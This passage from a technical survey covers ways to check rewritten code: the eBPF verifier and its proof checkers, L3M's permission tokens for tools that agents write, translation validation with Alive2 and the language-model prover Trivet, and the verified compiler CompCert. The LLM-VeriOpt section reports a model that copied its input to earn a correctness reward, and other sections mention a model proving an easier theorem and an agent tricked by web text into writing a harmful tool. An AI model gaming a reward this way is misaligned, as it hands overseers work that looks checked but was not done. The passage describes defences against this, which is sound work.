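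This approach makes the proofs harder. Even for a two-instruction program that reads a word and returns, Appel and Felty's proof needs an invariant that holds at every step of the run and includes the fact that the program hasn't overwritten itself. Proofs are harder still for programs that create data. Storing a new pair changes memory, so earlier facts such as "register 1 points to a pair" must be shown to hold for the new memory too. Appel and Felty track which addresses are in use and prove, for each type, that writing elsewhere leaves such facts true. Their method covers programs that never change existing data, and they left the others for later work.

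In exchange, they can also prove safety for a program that overwrites its own instructions as it runs, a guarantee that Necula's procedure can't express. Their logic can do this because it reads instructions from memory as numbers, as the processor does.

### Proofs inside the Linux kernel

eBPF, the descendant of the BSD Packet Filter, lets users run small programs inside the Linux kernel without supplying a proof. A part of the kernel called the eBPF verifier explores the paths through each program, tracks the range of values each register can have, and rejects the program if it can't establish that every memory access is safe. Accepted programs run at full speed, but the verifier also rejects many safe programs.

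*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes some data to an 800-byte buffer, finds its length, n, and then writes at most 800 − n more bytes after it. The second write can never pass the end of the buffer. But the verifier records n and 800 − n separately, each as a number from 0 to 800. It adds the two ranges, calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

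Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, a set of proposed changes to Linux, uses proofs to fill such gaps. When a safety check fails, the modified kernel pauses and writes a formula that is true exactly when the program can reach this point and break the rule. Here it is, slightly simplified,

0 ≤ n ≤ 800 and n + (800 − n) > 800.

The kernel sends the formula to an SMT solver, which runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel. If no value of n makes the formula true, the solver returns a proof of this. Here the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Its main steps simplify n + (800 − n) to 800 and derive a contradiction from 800 > 800. The kernel checks the steps and resumes its analysis. As in the 1996 scheme, the host writes the formula, but programs that the verifier can handle by itself need no proof.

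Sun tested the design, called BCF, on 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, and 403 of them passed. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check. Alexei Starovoitov (2025), who maintains eBPF, replied that many of the failures looked similar, and asked which gaps in the verifier the programs exposed beyond three patterns that Sun had named. If a few patterns cause most of the rejections, improving the verifier's handling of them might be simpler than adding a proof checker to the kernel.

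The checker has about 5,000 lines of code and 50 proof rules. Sun notes that two rules would be enough in theory, and that the others mostly shorten proofs. Sun also argues that the checker is easy to maintain because each rule is independent of the rest. This independence does make rules easier to read and add, but a single wrong rule is enough to defeat the whole checker. Sun's tests, which used proofs from a real solver, found no memory errors, but Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they tried to formalize the checker.

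One bug was in a rule that lets a proof replace "y × a < x × a" with a test on y, x and the sign of a. This is valid for ordinary whole numbers but can fail in 8-bit arithmetic. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the product 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, so the original comparison is true and its replacement is false. A proof can derive anything from the claim that true equals false. Cai and colleagues used this error to build a 13-step certificate that appears to refute any formula, and the kernel with Sun's checker accepted such forgeries. For some other steps, the checker accepted the user's conclusion without testing it. These unchecked steps made up 7.2% of the proof steps in BCF's evaluation files, although those proofs were not forged.

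Their replacement, Keel, reads the same certificates. Cai and colleagues wrote a version of the checker in Lean and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution. They then proved that the C version refines the Lean one and that its running time and memory use grow at most linearly with the input, so an attacker can't stall the kernel with a huge certificate. With the help of AI tools, they wrote more than 65,000 lines for the two proofs about the C code. Keel is 1.3 times faster overall than the checker it replaces. Each new rule now needs a correctness proof, which took a median of 35 lines for the 13 rules they added. The trusted base still includes the C compiler and the part of the eBPF verifier that writes the formulas.

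Other groups want to move more of the work out of the kernel. The earlier ExoBPF project required complete proofs in the general style of a proof assistant, and Cai and colleagues report that it ended after the proofs turned out to be very large. *VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) has programmers annotate their C code, verifies it outside the kernel, and compiles the annotations and proofs along with the program for a small checker. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a design close to Necula and Lee's, in which a certificate supplies the loop invariants and the kernel checks them with fixed rules. The prototype handles only some eBPF programs. Fink sees the safety policy as a central problem, because it has to cover every kernel function that an eBPF program may call, and these functions change as Linux does.

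### Tools that agents write for themselves

When agents write their own tools, the host needs a way to run the new code without trusting its author, as a kernel does with user code. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a system written in Lean for running AI agents, does this with types. A person gives an agent a *grant*, which might allow it to change files in one folder and fetch pages from two websites. The system turns each permission into a token, a value that only trusted code can create. Any operation that uses files, the network or other programs requires the matching token.

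An agent that keeps repeating a task, such as collecting every "to do" comment in a codebase, can write a Lean program to do it. Before adding the program to the agent's tools, L3M makes three checks:

- The program has a restricted form that excludes unsafe features, new axioms and any code that would create a token. Part of this check comes before Lean processes the source, because processing Lean source can itself run code.
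- The program declares which kinds of operation it uses, and it passes Lean's type checker. A program that fetches a web page without declaring network access fails here.
- The agent's own tokens cover everything the program declares.

The program's type thus replaces a separate safety proof. The policy is that a new tool can do no more than its author could. The "to do" collector declares only that it reads files, so it runs without review. If malicious text on a web page tricks the agent into writing a harmful tool, that tool can still use only the permissions it was granted.

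Eisenach and colleagues say their theorem covers only the functions and definitions that a program names directly. For the rest, they argue that these checks, together with Lean's trusted processing, confine any malicious program. They have tested this claim but not proved it. A grant can also be too broad. For example, an agent allowed to read private source code and contact any website can leak the code without breaking a rule.

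*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes certificates for single actions instead of programs. An AI agent would submit each action with evidence that the action complies with a fixed policy, and a verifier could check the evidence without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all of its private data.

### Safe code that computes the wrong answer

Line 4 of the kernel-table program adds 1 to the data word. If a rewriter changes it to add 2, the verification condition stays the same, because it doesn't include the value that line 6 writes. The kernel therefore accepts the new program with the old proof. Similarly, L3M's checks would still pass if the "to do" collector missed half the comments. Eisenach and colleagues write of their theorems that "nothing says a patch is correct".

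Because a safety policy doesn't specify what results a program should produce, it is also convenient for a long series of changes. The host checks each version directly against the policy, so small deviations can't add up from one version to the next. Even if a thousand rewrites completely change the program's purpose, it needs no new policy unless the host's rules change.

Necula and Lee's formulas can express more than safety. A policy can include a *postcondition*, a requirement on the state when the program finishes, though their examples leave it empty. For example, the kernel could require that a program leave a writable data word exactly 1 larger than before. A program that added 2 would not meet this requirement. But the requirement fits only this one program, so a host that wants correct results from all its code needs a separate standard for each program. If a change is meant to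 preserve behavior, the old version can be that standard.

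## Checking one change at a time: translation validation

*Translation validation* checks each run of a rewriter separately. It tries to prove that the output code refines the input code, and the proof covers only that run.

*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed the method as a way to check compilers. The paper argues that if a compiler is instead proved correct for every program, even a minor revision means redoing the proof, which discourages people from improving the compiler. A validator examines only the compiler's input and output, so developers can change the compiler freely. This also makes the method suitable for language models, since nobody knows how to prove that a language model always rewrites code correctly.

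Pnueli and colleagues' compiler translated SIGNAL, a language for control software that runs forever, into C. One SIGNAL program reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads another, so the inputs 3 and 5 produce 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The C version takes several small steps to produce each output, and partway through them its variables match nothing in the SIGNAL program. Pnueli and colleagues therefore compare the programs only at one line near the end of each round of steps. The translation is correct if the values at that line always form a possible run of the SIGNAL program.

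The tool's analyzer compares the programs and writes either a proof or a scenario in which they behave differently. A simple proof checker then tests the proof.

### An 8-bit example

Most current validators rely on an SMT solver. The validator encodes both versions as formulas, and the solver searches for an input on which the new version does something the old one didn't allow. Such an input is a counterexample. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the change is proved correct. If it stops without an answer or runs out of time, the change is neither proved nor disproved.

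Suppose a rewriter replaces (x × 2) / 2 with x, where x is a signed 8-bit number, from −128 to 127. The change is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but x × 2 may not fit into 8 bits.

If the arithmetic wraps around, the question for the solver is whether some x satisfies

wrap(x × 2) / 2 ≠ x.

The solver can return x = 64. Doubling 64 gives 128, which wraps around to −128, and half of that is −64. The old code returns −64 and the new code returns 64, so the change is wrong. The results differ for every x above 63 or below −64, half of all 8-bit numbers.

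If overflow is undefined, the old code promises nothing for those numbers, and the question becomes whether some x satisfies

−128 ≤ x × 2 ≤ 127 and (x × 2) / 2 ≠ x.

No value of x is a counterexample, so changing (x × 2) / 2 to x is a valid refinement. The reverse change, from x to (x × 2) / 2, is invalid. For x = 64, the old code returns 64, while the new code overflows and has no defined result.

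Compilers routinely make one-way changes like this. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that C guarantees the sum of two ints only within a range that may be as small as −32,767 to 32,767. The compiler usually widens this to the full 32-bit range, and the processor then wraps any sum that falls outside it. Each step defines more cases than the one before, so no step would be correct in reverse.

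A valid refinement can still surprise people. On a processor that wraps around, the old code returned −64 for x = 64, and some users may depend on that result. The new code returns 64, and its certificate is still valid because the language does not guarantee −64.

Real compilers also need to distinguish degrees of undefinedness. LLVM, a compiler framework that compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift share, treats division by zero as immediate undefined behavior, after which the program may do anything. An overflow in a multiplication marked "no signed wrap" is milder. It produces *poison*, a value that spoils every result computed from it but does no damage unless the program acts on it, for example by using it to choose a branch. This lets the compiler calculate something early, before it is clear whether the program will need the result. Refinement in LLVM then means that, for every input:

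- if the old code triggers immediate undefined behavior, the new code may do anything;
- if the old code returns poison, the new code may return any value or poison, but must not trigger immediate undefined behavior;
- if the old code returns an ordinary value, the new code must return the same value.

### Two ways to handle loops

A loop can run any number of times, so it doesn't translate directly into a formula of fixed length. One solution is a *simulation relation*, which pairs up points in the two programs and states how their variables correspond whenever the programs reach those points. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) describes a validator built on this idea for GCC, a widely used C compiler. In a simplified version of an example from that paper, the original and optimized loops both fill an array, but the optimized one replaces a multiplication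 with a running total.

```
Old                        New
i = 0                      j = 0
while i < n:               r = 3
    a[i] = g * i + 3       h = g
    i = i + 1              while j < n:
                               a[j] = r
                               j = j + 1
                               r = r + h
```

The relation at the start of each pass is

i = j, g = h and g × i + 3 = r.

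The relation holds at the start, when i and j are 0 and r is 3. Each pass adds 1 to i and j and adds h to r. For the relation to still hold, g × (i + 1) + 3 must equal r + h, which follows from the three equations above. Because i = j, both loops also stop after the same number of passes. By induction, they write the same values for every n.

The old loop reads g from memory on every pass and the new one reads it once, so the proof holds only if writing to a[i] never overwrites g. The write could overwrite g if i runs past the end of the array. GCC assumes that this doesn't happen, and so does Necula's validator.

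Necula showed that a validator for GCC could usually work out the simulation relation with simple heuristics, by comparing the program before and after each pass, so the compiler didn't need to supply it. The validator handled GCC compiling itself and the Linux kernel, and took about as much effort to build as a single compiler pass. It made compilation four times slower. For most optimizations it rarely raised a false alarm, but for some it rejected correct changes in about 10% of functions. These false alarms are a nuisance for someone looking for compiler bugs, but if the compiler responds by keeping the old code, the program only loses some speed.

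The other solution is to *unroll* each loop, which means copying its body a fixed number of times and checking only the runs that finish within that many iterations. This removes the need for a relation but leaves longer runs unchecked.

### Alive2

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021), built for LLVM, is the best-known validator that unrolls loops. LLVM translates programs into an intermediate language and does much of its optimization there. Alive2 takes a function in this language before and after optimization and uses the solver z3 to check that the new version refines the old one. It splits this into smaller checks, such as whether the new function can trigger undefined behavior where the old one didn't, return a different value, or leave different contents in memory. If a check fails, the developer learns which requirement the change broke.

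Checking each function separately is enough to validate the whole program, because a function given inputs that refine the old inputs produces outputs that refine the old outputs.

Lopes and colleagues wanted Alive2 to raise no false alarms, since developers soon ignore a tool that raises many. When Alive2 encounters an operation it doesn't model, it assumes the operation can do almost anything. If the solver then finds a counterexample that depends on that operation, Alive2 lists the unsupported feature instead of reporting a bug.

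Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests, about 36,000 of which test changes to code in the intermediate language. These tests normally pass, but a test might check only that the optimized code contains a shift instead of a division. Alive2 compares the code before and after optimization on every input it covers. It reported 121 violations of refinement, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. The team reported 47 new bugs to LLVM's developers, who had fixed 28 of them by the time the paper came out, some with the team's patches.

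One of the bugs resembles the 8-bit example. LLVM rewrote a + b + c + d as (a + c) + (b + d), so that a vector instruction could do two additions at once, but kept the "no signed wrap" mark on the additions. If a = c = 100 and b = d = −100, adding from left to right gives 0, 100 and 0, which all fit in 8 bits. The new code starts with 100 + 100 = 200, which doesn't fit, so it returns poison where the old code returned 0. Removing the mark fixed the bug, because the two sums then wrap around to −56 and 56, which add up to 0.

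Other violations exposed inconsistent interpretations of LLVM's language. The manual didn't specify how poison interacts with the instruction that selects one of two values. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible meanings, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. Each part could be correct under the meaning it relied on while the compiled program was wrong. The project led to eight patches to the manual as well as fixes to the code.

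Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*, extended Alive2's treatment of memory and found 21 more bugs. They describe a pointer as a block of memory plus a position within it. In one of their examples, a function allocates a block, stores 42 in it, calls another function and returns the block's contents. The optimized version drops the block and returns 42. This is correct because the other function never receives the block's address, and in the formula a newly allocated block is different from every block the other function can reach.

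Memory allocation can fail, and many C programs don't check for this before using the result. Under a literal reading, such a program has undefined behavior when allocation fails, so the validator might accept an optimization that breaks the runs in which allocation succeeds. Lee and colleagues gave allocation a different formal meaning to prevent this.

Alive2 originally checked only LLVM's intermediate language. In *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, Berger, Briles and colleagues applied it to the last stage of compilation, which produces machine code for 64-bit ARM processors. They translated the machine code back into LLVM's intermediate language, using a translator generated from ARM's specification, and had Alive2 compare the result with the code that went into that stage. They found 45 bugs this way.

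LLVM's developers also use Alive2 before they make a change. They can paste a proposed optimization into a public website and get a proof or a counterexample. Berger and colleagues count more than 1,300 LLVM changes whose descriptions cite Alive2 as evidence that the change is correct.

### What Alive2 leaves unchecked

Besides running Alive2 on short unit tests, Lopes and colleagues ran it while compiling five real programs, including the database SQLite and the compression tool gzip. The optimizer made about 24,400 changes to functions, and the combined results are as follows.

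| Result | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 5,364 | 22% |
| Violation found | 84 | 0.3% |
| Solver ran out of time or memory | 5,934 | 24% |
| Function uses an unsupported feature | 12,840 | 53% |

The solver gave up on the few remaining cases for other reasons. Most of the unsupported functions used function pointers or library functions that Alive2 didn't model, and more engineering can add that support. The timeouts are harder to fix, since allowing the solver five minutes per query instead of one raised the number of proofs by less than 5%.

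Proofs about loops hold only up to the bound, and the bound is hard to choose. An optimization that combines 32 passes of a loop into one vector operation needs at least 64 unrolled passes for the check to cover two passes of the new loop. Each additional unrolled pass makes the formula longer, and in the unit tests the number of proofs fell as the bound rose.

To see whether the gaps matter in practice, Lopes and colleagues picked 36 LLVM bugs that others had reported. Alive2 caught 29. It missed one because the code contained an infinite loop, and another because the loop needed about 65,000 passes before the versions differed. It missed the other five because it assumed that a called function never changes the caller's local variables, even if it can reach them. When the researchers rewrote the missed examples to avoid these limits, Alive2 found all but one.

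A proof from Alive2 also depends on z3 being correct. While developing the tool, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could make z3 give a wrong answer. The 1998 design had a separate checker for the analyzer's proofs, but Alive2 accepts z3's answer of "unsatisfiable" without such a check, so its result does not come with a certificate.

### Trivet: proofs from a language model

*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the solver with a language model that has to prove its answer in Lean. The system, Trivet, can also treat the number of bits as a variable, so one Lean proof can cover every width. Alive2 would need to check the 8-bit example again for 16, 32 and 64 bits.

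An ordinary program, with no language model involved, first writes the theorem that the new code refines the old, along with an outline of its proof that Liao and colleagues call a *scaffold*. The outline splits the proof according to everything that might be undefined. For the change from (x × 2) / 2 to x, the main cases would be:

- x is already poison. The old code returns poison, and the new code does nothing worse, so this case is finished.
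- x × 2 overflows. The old code returns poison again, so this case is finished too.
- x × 2 fits. Here the outline leaves a hole, and the model has to prove that (x × 2) / 2 = x.

Trivet then runs two searches in parallel. In one, GPT-5.5 fills the holes, using Lean's error messages to repair failed attempts. Trivet accepts the result only if:

1. Lean's kernel accepts the completed proof;
2. the proof contains no placeholder for a missing step;
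3. the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms;
4. both versions of the code and the statement of the theorem are unchanged.

The last two conditions stop the model from assuming something false or proving an easier theorem. In the other search, GPT-5.5 suggests specific inputs and widths on which the change might fail. A fixed program evaluates both versions on them in Lean and, if refinement fails, turns the result into a proof that the change is invalid. The model has five attempts, and the first search to succeed ends the other.

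Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 changes based on real LLVM code. It proved all 74 valid changes and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Half of the 148 changes are versions of the other half in which the width is a variable, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

The exception was a loop that adds x to a total n times, which the new code replaces with x × n. The two agree in ordinary arithmetic, but if n is 0 and x is poison, the loop returns 0 without using x, while the multiplication returns poison. In its five attempts, GPT-5.5 found no counterexample that Lean confirmed.

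Trivet proved all 30 valid fixed-width changes without loops, and Alive2 proved 20 within two hours. This comparison favors Trivet because Liao and colleagues deliberately included 15 changes that Alive2 couldn't settle within its usual ten seconds. On the other 15, Alive2 took less than a second each and Trivet typically took almost eight minutes. Alive2 also refuted 29 of the 30 invalid changes of this kind, usually in about a tenth of a second. It therefore makes sense to try Alive2 first and use the language model only for what remains. For example, Alive2 ran for two hours without settling whether (x / y) × y is never greater than x for unsigned 32-bit numbers, and Trivet proved it in under six minutes.

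Without the outline, the same model had to write whole proofs and settled 26 fewer cases. For loop-free changes that both setups could settle, the outline cut the average cost of a proof from $13.23 to $1.47, and of a refutation from $3.15 to $0.08.

Trivet's proofs about loops hold for any number of passes, but it supports only simple loops that the new code replaces with loop-free code. In one example, the old code computes n / a, rounded down, and counts how many times it can subtract b from the result. The new code returns n / (a × b). If x is what remains and q is the count so far, the model has to supply an invariant such as

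q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a × b)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each subtraction raises q by 1 and lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by 1, so the sum stays the same. The loop ends when x is less than b. Then ⌊x / b⌋ is 0, and q is the answer. Trivet can't yet handle memory or floating-point numbers, which Alive2 at least partly supports.

### Training a model on the validator's verdicts

A validator can also help to train the rewriter. In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3B, a small language model, to replace an LLVM pass that makes thousands of small local simplifications. Before training, 73.2% of the model's answers passed Alive2, but in 56.8% of all cases the model had returned its input unchanged. Unchanged code is always a valid refinement, so a reward based only on Alive2's verdict would encourage the model to do nothing.

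Their basic reward was therefore

t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b,

where t is 1 if the answer has the right format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it correct, m is 1 if it matches LLVM's own result exactly, and b, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the two are. A correct answer that differs from LLVM's earns between 2 and 3 points, and an incorrect one in the right format earns at most 2. Early attempts mostly failed, so Fang and colleagues collected the failures with Alive2's error messages and trained the model to predict those messages and correct its own code. In the last stage they dropped the comparison with LLVM and rewarded estimated speed, but only for code that Alive2 had proved correct.

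After training, 89.9% of answers passed and only 1.5% were copies. By LLVM's estimates of how long each instruction takes, the new code ran 2.3 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for LLVM's handwritten pass. The model beat that pass on 20% of functions and did worse on 23%. When a check failed, the system kept the original code, so a model error lost the speedup but didn't produce wrong code unless Alive2 missed the error.

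These figures come from favorable test cases. Fang and colleagues used functions of at most 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) and excluded any on which Alive2 couldn't prove LLVM's own result correct. They also found a couple of cases that Alive2 had judged wrongly, probably because of loops. Such cases were rare here because small local simplifications seldom change loops. A model rewarded for faster loops would have more chances to learn changes that go wrong only after more iterations than Alive2 checks.

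The system in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) uses Alive2 to check a fine-tuned model's changes while the model is running. If a change fails, the model tries again with Alive2's feedback. The system's changes were reliable but conservative, and it didn't outperform the handwritten optimizer it was imitating.

### Edits in ordinary languages

Coding agents mostly edit programs in languages such as Python, C and Rust. Validating those edits requires giving both versions a formal meaning. For C, C++ and Rust, one can compile both versions into LLVM's intermediate language and compare them there, but then the part of the compiler that does this must also be trusted. Coverage can also be low. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of the test programs in an earlier project that had a language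 model rewrite code with vector instructions. Filling the gap with a language model's judgment is risky. The same paper cites a system that combined a bounded checker with such a judge and accepted 33.8% of incorrect changes.

Ye and colleagues instead had agents translate whole applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, where programs already have a formal meaning. Agents then wrote faster versions of 92 functions in 17 applications and proved each one equal to the Lean function it replaced. The proofs don't cover the translation into Lean, which was checked only by testing, so translation errors could go undetected. Translation can also slow a function down more than optimization speeds it up, since only 15 of the 92 optimized functions were faster than their counterparts in the original language. The method excludes functions that read files, use the network or call code written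 in other languages, because Lean doesn't define what those operations do.

Validation also requires matching old functions to new ones. Compilers usually make this easy by keeping a function's name and parameters, but agents often move code between functions. Alive2 treats a call in the new code that matches no call in the old code as an error. A C version of edit A, which moves the loop of `average` into a helper, would fail the check until someone copied the helper's body back into the caller. For larger reorganizations, Ye and colleagues suggest comparing only the functions that a module offers to the rest of the program. Its internal helpers can then change freely, but the proofs are longer. If the change also alters a data type that other modules use, the proof needs a relation between the old type and the new one, because the two versions no longer return the same kind of value.

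The remaining obstacle is size, but a large change can be split into small ones. Compilers do this by working in passes, and a validator can check each pass separately. If version 2 refines version 1 and version 3 refines version 2, then version 3 refines version 1, so the small proofs together prove the whole change. An agent rewriting a 500-line function could likewise submit twenty small steps, each checked on its own. If one step fails, the agent knows which one to repair and can keep the steps before it.

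## Proving the rewriting tool once: verified compilers

Translation validation has to check each run of the rewriter separately, and a check can end without an answer. If the rewriter is an ordinary program, someone can instead prove once that it handles every input correctly. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues have developed since the mid-2000s. It handles almost all of C and produces code for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. Its developers wrote most of it in the language of the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), so they could prove theorems about the compiler's own code. Rocq converts that code into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, to make a compiler that people can run.

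### The theorem and its conditions

Write Comp(S) = C if the compiler turns the source program S into the compiled program C. The theorem that Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, sets out is, for every S, C and behavior B:

if Comp(S) = C, S can behave as B, and B involves nothing undefined, then C can behave as B.

A behavior here means whether the program stops, its exit code, and the sequence of its inputs and outputs, but not its speed or memory use. Leroy's model gives every program unlimited memory, so the theorem doesn't cover a compiled program that runs out of memory.

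Under the formula, C can do whatever S does, while refinement requires that S could have done whatever C does. If C had two possible behaviors, the formula could hold even though one of them was unwanted. Leroy rules this out by proving separately that the assembly code has only one possible behavior for given inputs, which must then be the behavior of S. This indirect method is easier because the proof can follow the old program step by step. It works because the source language in this paper has a fixed order of evaluation, which an earlier pass of CompCert chooses wherever the C language leaves it open.

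The condition "Comp(S) = C" lets the compiler refuse a program, so the theorem only rules out wrong code that the compiler produces without warning. As Leroy points out, a compiler that reported an error for every program would satisfy the theorem, so the developers need tests to find out whether CompCert compiles the programs people care about.

The theorem needs the condition about undefined behavior because useful optimizations would violate a stricter theorem without it. Suppose a program divides by a number that might be zero and never uses the result. Deleting the division saves time, but if the number is zero, the original program goes wrong and the optimized one doesn't. Because of this condition, the theorem doesn't cover a C program that, say, writes past the end of an array. Someone has to rule out such errors separately, by analyzing the source code or proving it safe.

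A looser theorem could require only that the compiled program meet the same specification as the source. If the specification is "print a prime number", the compiler could replace a program that prints 7 with one that prints 11. Leroy rejected this option because the proof would depend on each program's specification.

### A simulation proof for one small pass

The proof uses simulation relations, like the one that matched the two versions of an array loop in the last section. The validator there needed a relation for only one pair of programs, but a verified compiler needs one that works for every pair a pass can produce.

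Take a pass that removes instructions that do nothing. In the small language below, each line names the line that runs next.

```
Old                            New
1: x = 5, go to 2              1: x = 5, go to 3
2: do nothing, go to 3
3: print x, go to 4            3: print x, go to 4
4: stop                        4: stop
```

For any line k, let real(k) be the first line, starting from k, that does something. Here real(2) is 3, and real(k) is k for the other lines. The pass replaces every "go to k" with "go to real(k)". The two programs match if their variables have the same values and the new program is at line real(k) whenever the old one is at line k.

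The proof has one case for each kind of instruction:

- **Assignment.** Both programs compute the same value, because their variables agree. The old one moves to some line k and the new one to real(k), so they still match.
- **Print.** Both print the same value and move on in the same way.
- **Do nothing.** The old program moves from k to the next line, and the new one stays where it is. Both lines have the same real line, so the programs still match.
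- **Stop.** Both stop.

These four cases cover every program in the language, however long it is.

But this proof has a gap. Suppose line 2 does nothing and goes to line 3, and line 3 does nothing and goes back to line 2, so the old program runs forever. Then real(2) has no sensible value, and a careless programmer might have the pass use 4, the line that stops. All four cases of the proof still hold. The old program moves back and forth between lines 2 and 3 while the new one stays at line 4, and they match after every step, even though the new program stops.

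Leroy calls this problem infinite stuttering. To rule it out, the programmer assigns a number to each state of the old program and proves that the number falls whenever the old program takes a step and the new one does not. In the original example, this can be the number of do-nothing lines before the next real one, which is 1 at line 2 and 0 at line 3. No such number exists for the endless loop, so the proof fails, and the programmer has to change the pass to leave one of the do-nothing lines in place.

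### Twenty passes, some with unproved parts

Refinements can be chained, so Leroy can prove that two verified compilers run in sequence make a verified compiler. Each pass can therefore have its own proof. The commented source code of CompCert (2025) lists 20 passes that go through ten languages, from C to assembly. Some passes optimize, for example by replacing a variable with a known constant. Others only translate, and Leroy found several of these surprisingly tricky to prove correct, although textbooks often treat them as obvious.

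Some steps, mainly register allocation, run code that nobody has proved correct. A program can use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, so the compiler must decide which variables share one. Two variables can't share a register if the program needs both values at the same time. Finding an assignment that limits the time spent moving values to and from memory takes elaborate heuristics. Checking an assignment is easier because the checker only has to look for conflicts. In 2009, CompCert used an unproved program to choose the assignment and a proved checker to test it. Since version 2.0, in 2013, CompCert has validated the output of the whole register allocator in this way.

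Leroy proves that an unproved rewriter followed by a verified checker is a verified compiler if a failed check counts as a compile-time error. If an optimization's input and output are in the same language, the compiler can keep the old code instead of reporting an error. In Leroy's experience, verifying only the checker saves work on advanced optimizations but less on plain translations and simple optimizations, for which proving the rewriter directly is about as easy.

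### Testing a compiler that has a proof

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-known test of CompCert against other C compilers. The researchers wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. These programs don't depend on any of the 191 kinds of undefined behavior in the C standard, or on the 52 cases in which the compiler may choose among several results, so each has one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for a compiler that disagreed with the majority.

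In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. Several of these compilers were routinely used for safety-critical systems. A version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a comparison of 1 with 255, so that 1 was treated as greater.

CompCert had such bugs too, but only in parts that its proof didn't cover. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the paper as reporting that Csmith found optimizer errors in all the other compilers but not in CompCert. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer find cases where CompCert's development version produced wrong code, despite about six years of processor time.

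Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran two million more random programs through CompCert 2.0 and 2.1 and again found no wrong code. GCC and Clang (LLVM's C compiler) made only one error between them in that test, but Regehr had turned their optimizers off. With optimization on, he expected them to miscompile a few programs in a million. Leroy replied that Csmith had helped greatly by finding several cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. The theorem allows such failures, since they produce no code.

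The 2011 version of Csmith didn't generate floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers, so CompCert's clean record in those tests doesn't extend to code that uses them. For such code, confidence in CompCert rests mostly on the proof.

### What the proof leaves to trust

*Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists what someone who relies on CompCert still has to trust:

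- Rocq's logic, its conversion of code into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler;
- the formal definition of C;
- the front end, which turns ordinary C into the form that the proof starts from;
- a late step, written directly in OCaml, that expands some shorthand instructions into real assembly code;
- CompCert's agreement with other compilers about how functions pass values to each other, which matters when a program uses libraries that those compilers built.

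*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) counts the formal definition of the assembly language and some of the techniques for calling unproved code from inside the compiler among the things that must be trusted.

This list has become shorter over the years. CompCert's developers added a verified parser in 2014 and a verified type checker in 2015. Until 2021, the trusted front end also handled bit fields (struct members only a few bits wide). In version 3.10, the developers gave bit fields a formal meaning and moved their compilation into the proved part.

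Companies that write safety-critical software have started to rely on the proof. Aviation rules require evidence about the code that the aircraft runs, and Leroy describes the usual ways to get it as extra testing, turning off optimizations and, in extreme cases, reading the assembly code by hand. In March 2026, CompCert's developers announced that the compiler had qualified for use in a new multi-function computer for the ATR 42 and 72 regional airliners. For the first time, a manufacturer could count the use of a compiler as evidence under DO-178C, the main standard for avionics software. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that formal verification of the source code can now replace some of the tests on the compiled code that the standard would otherwise require. AbsInt has an interest in the announcement because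 it sells CompCert, but the qualification itself is an outside judgment.

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system whose developers generate C code, compile it with CompCert, and strictly avoid CompCert's unproved extensions to C.

### Why the theorem doesn't extend to a language model

CompCert's theorem covers every C program the compiler accepts, but it applies only to that compiler. The proof follows the compiler's code case by case, just as the proof about do-nothing lines has a case for each kind of instruction.

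A language model has no such list of cases. Its edits come from arithmetic on billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to divide that arithmetic into steps that each preserve behavior. It is also false that the edits always preserve behavior, since the models that Dristi and Dwyer tested often changed behavior they were supposed to keep.

Compiling the model's code with CompCert doesn't catch the model's mistakes either. CompCert's theorem relates the assembly code only to the source code that the compiler received, so if a model breaks a function while simplifying it, CompCert faithfully compiles the broken function.

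Leroy's result about checkers applies to language models. A model can play the role of CompCert's heuristic register allocator, with a verified checker validating its output, and the combination never produces wrong code. The checker may reject many good edits, however, because a general checker has to prove each edit correct without any hints.

### Sending the reasons along with the code

In credible compilation, which Martin Rinard proposed in 1999, the rewriter supplies that explanation as a certificate. An optimizer has to establish some facts before it makes a change, and if it records them, the checker doesn't have to rediscover them.

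Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *Crellvm*, applied this to LLVM. One of their examples is an optimization that adds up constants:

```
Old                     New
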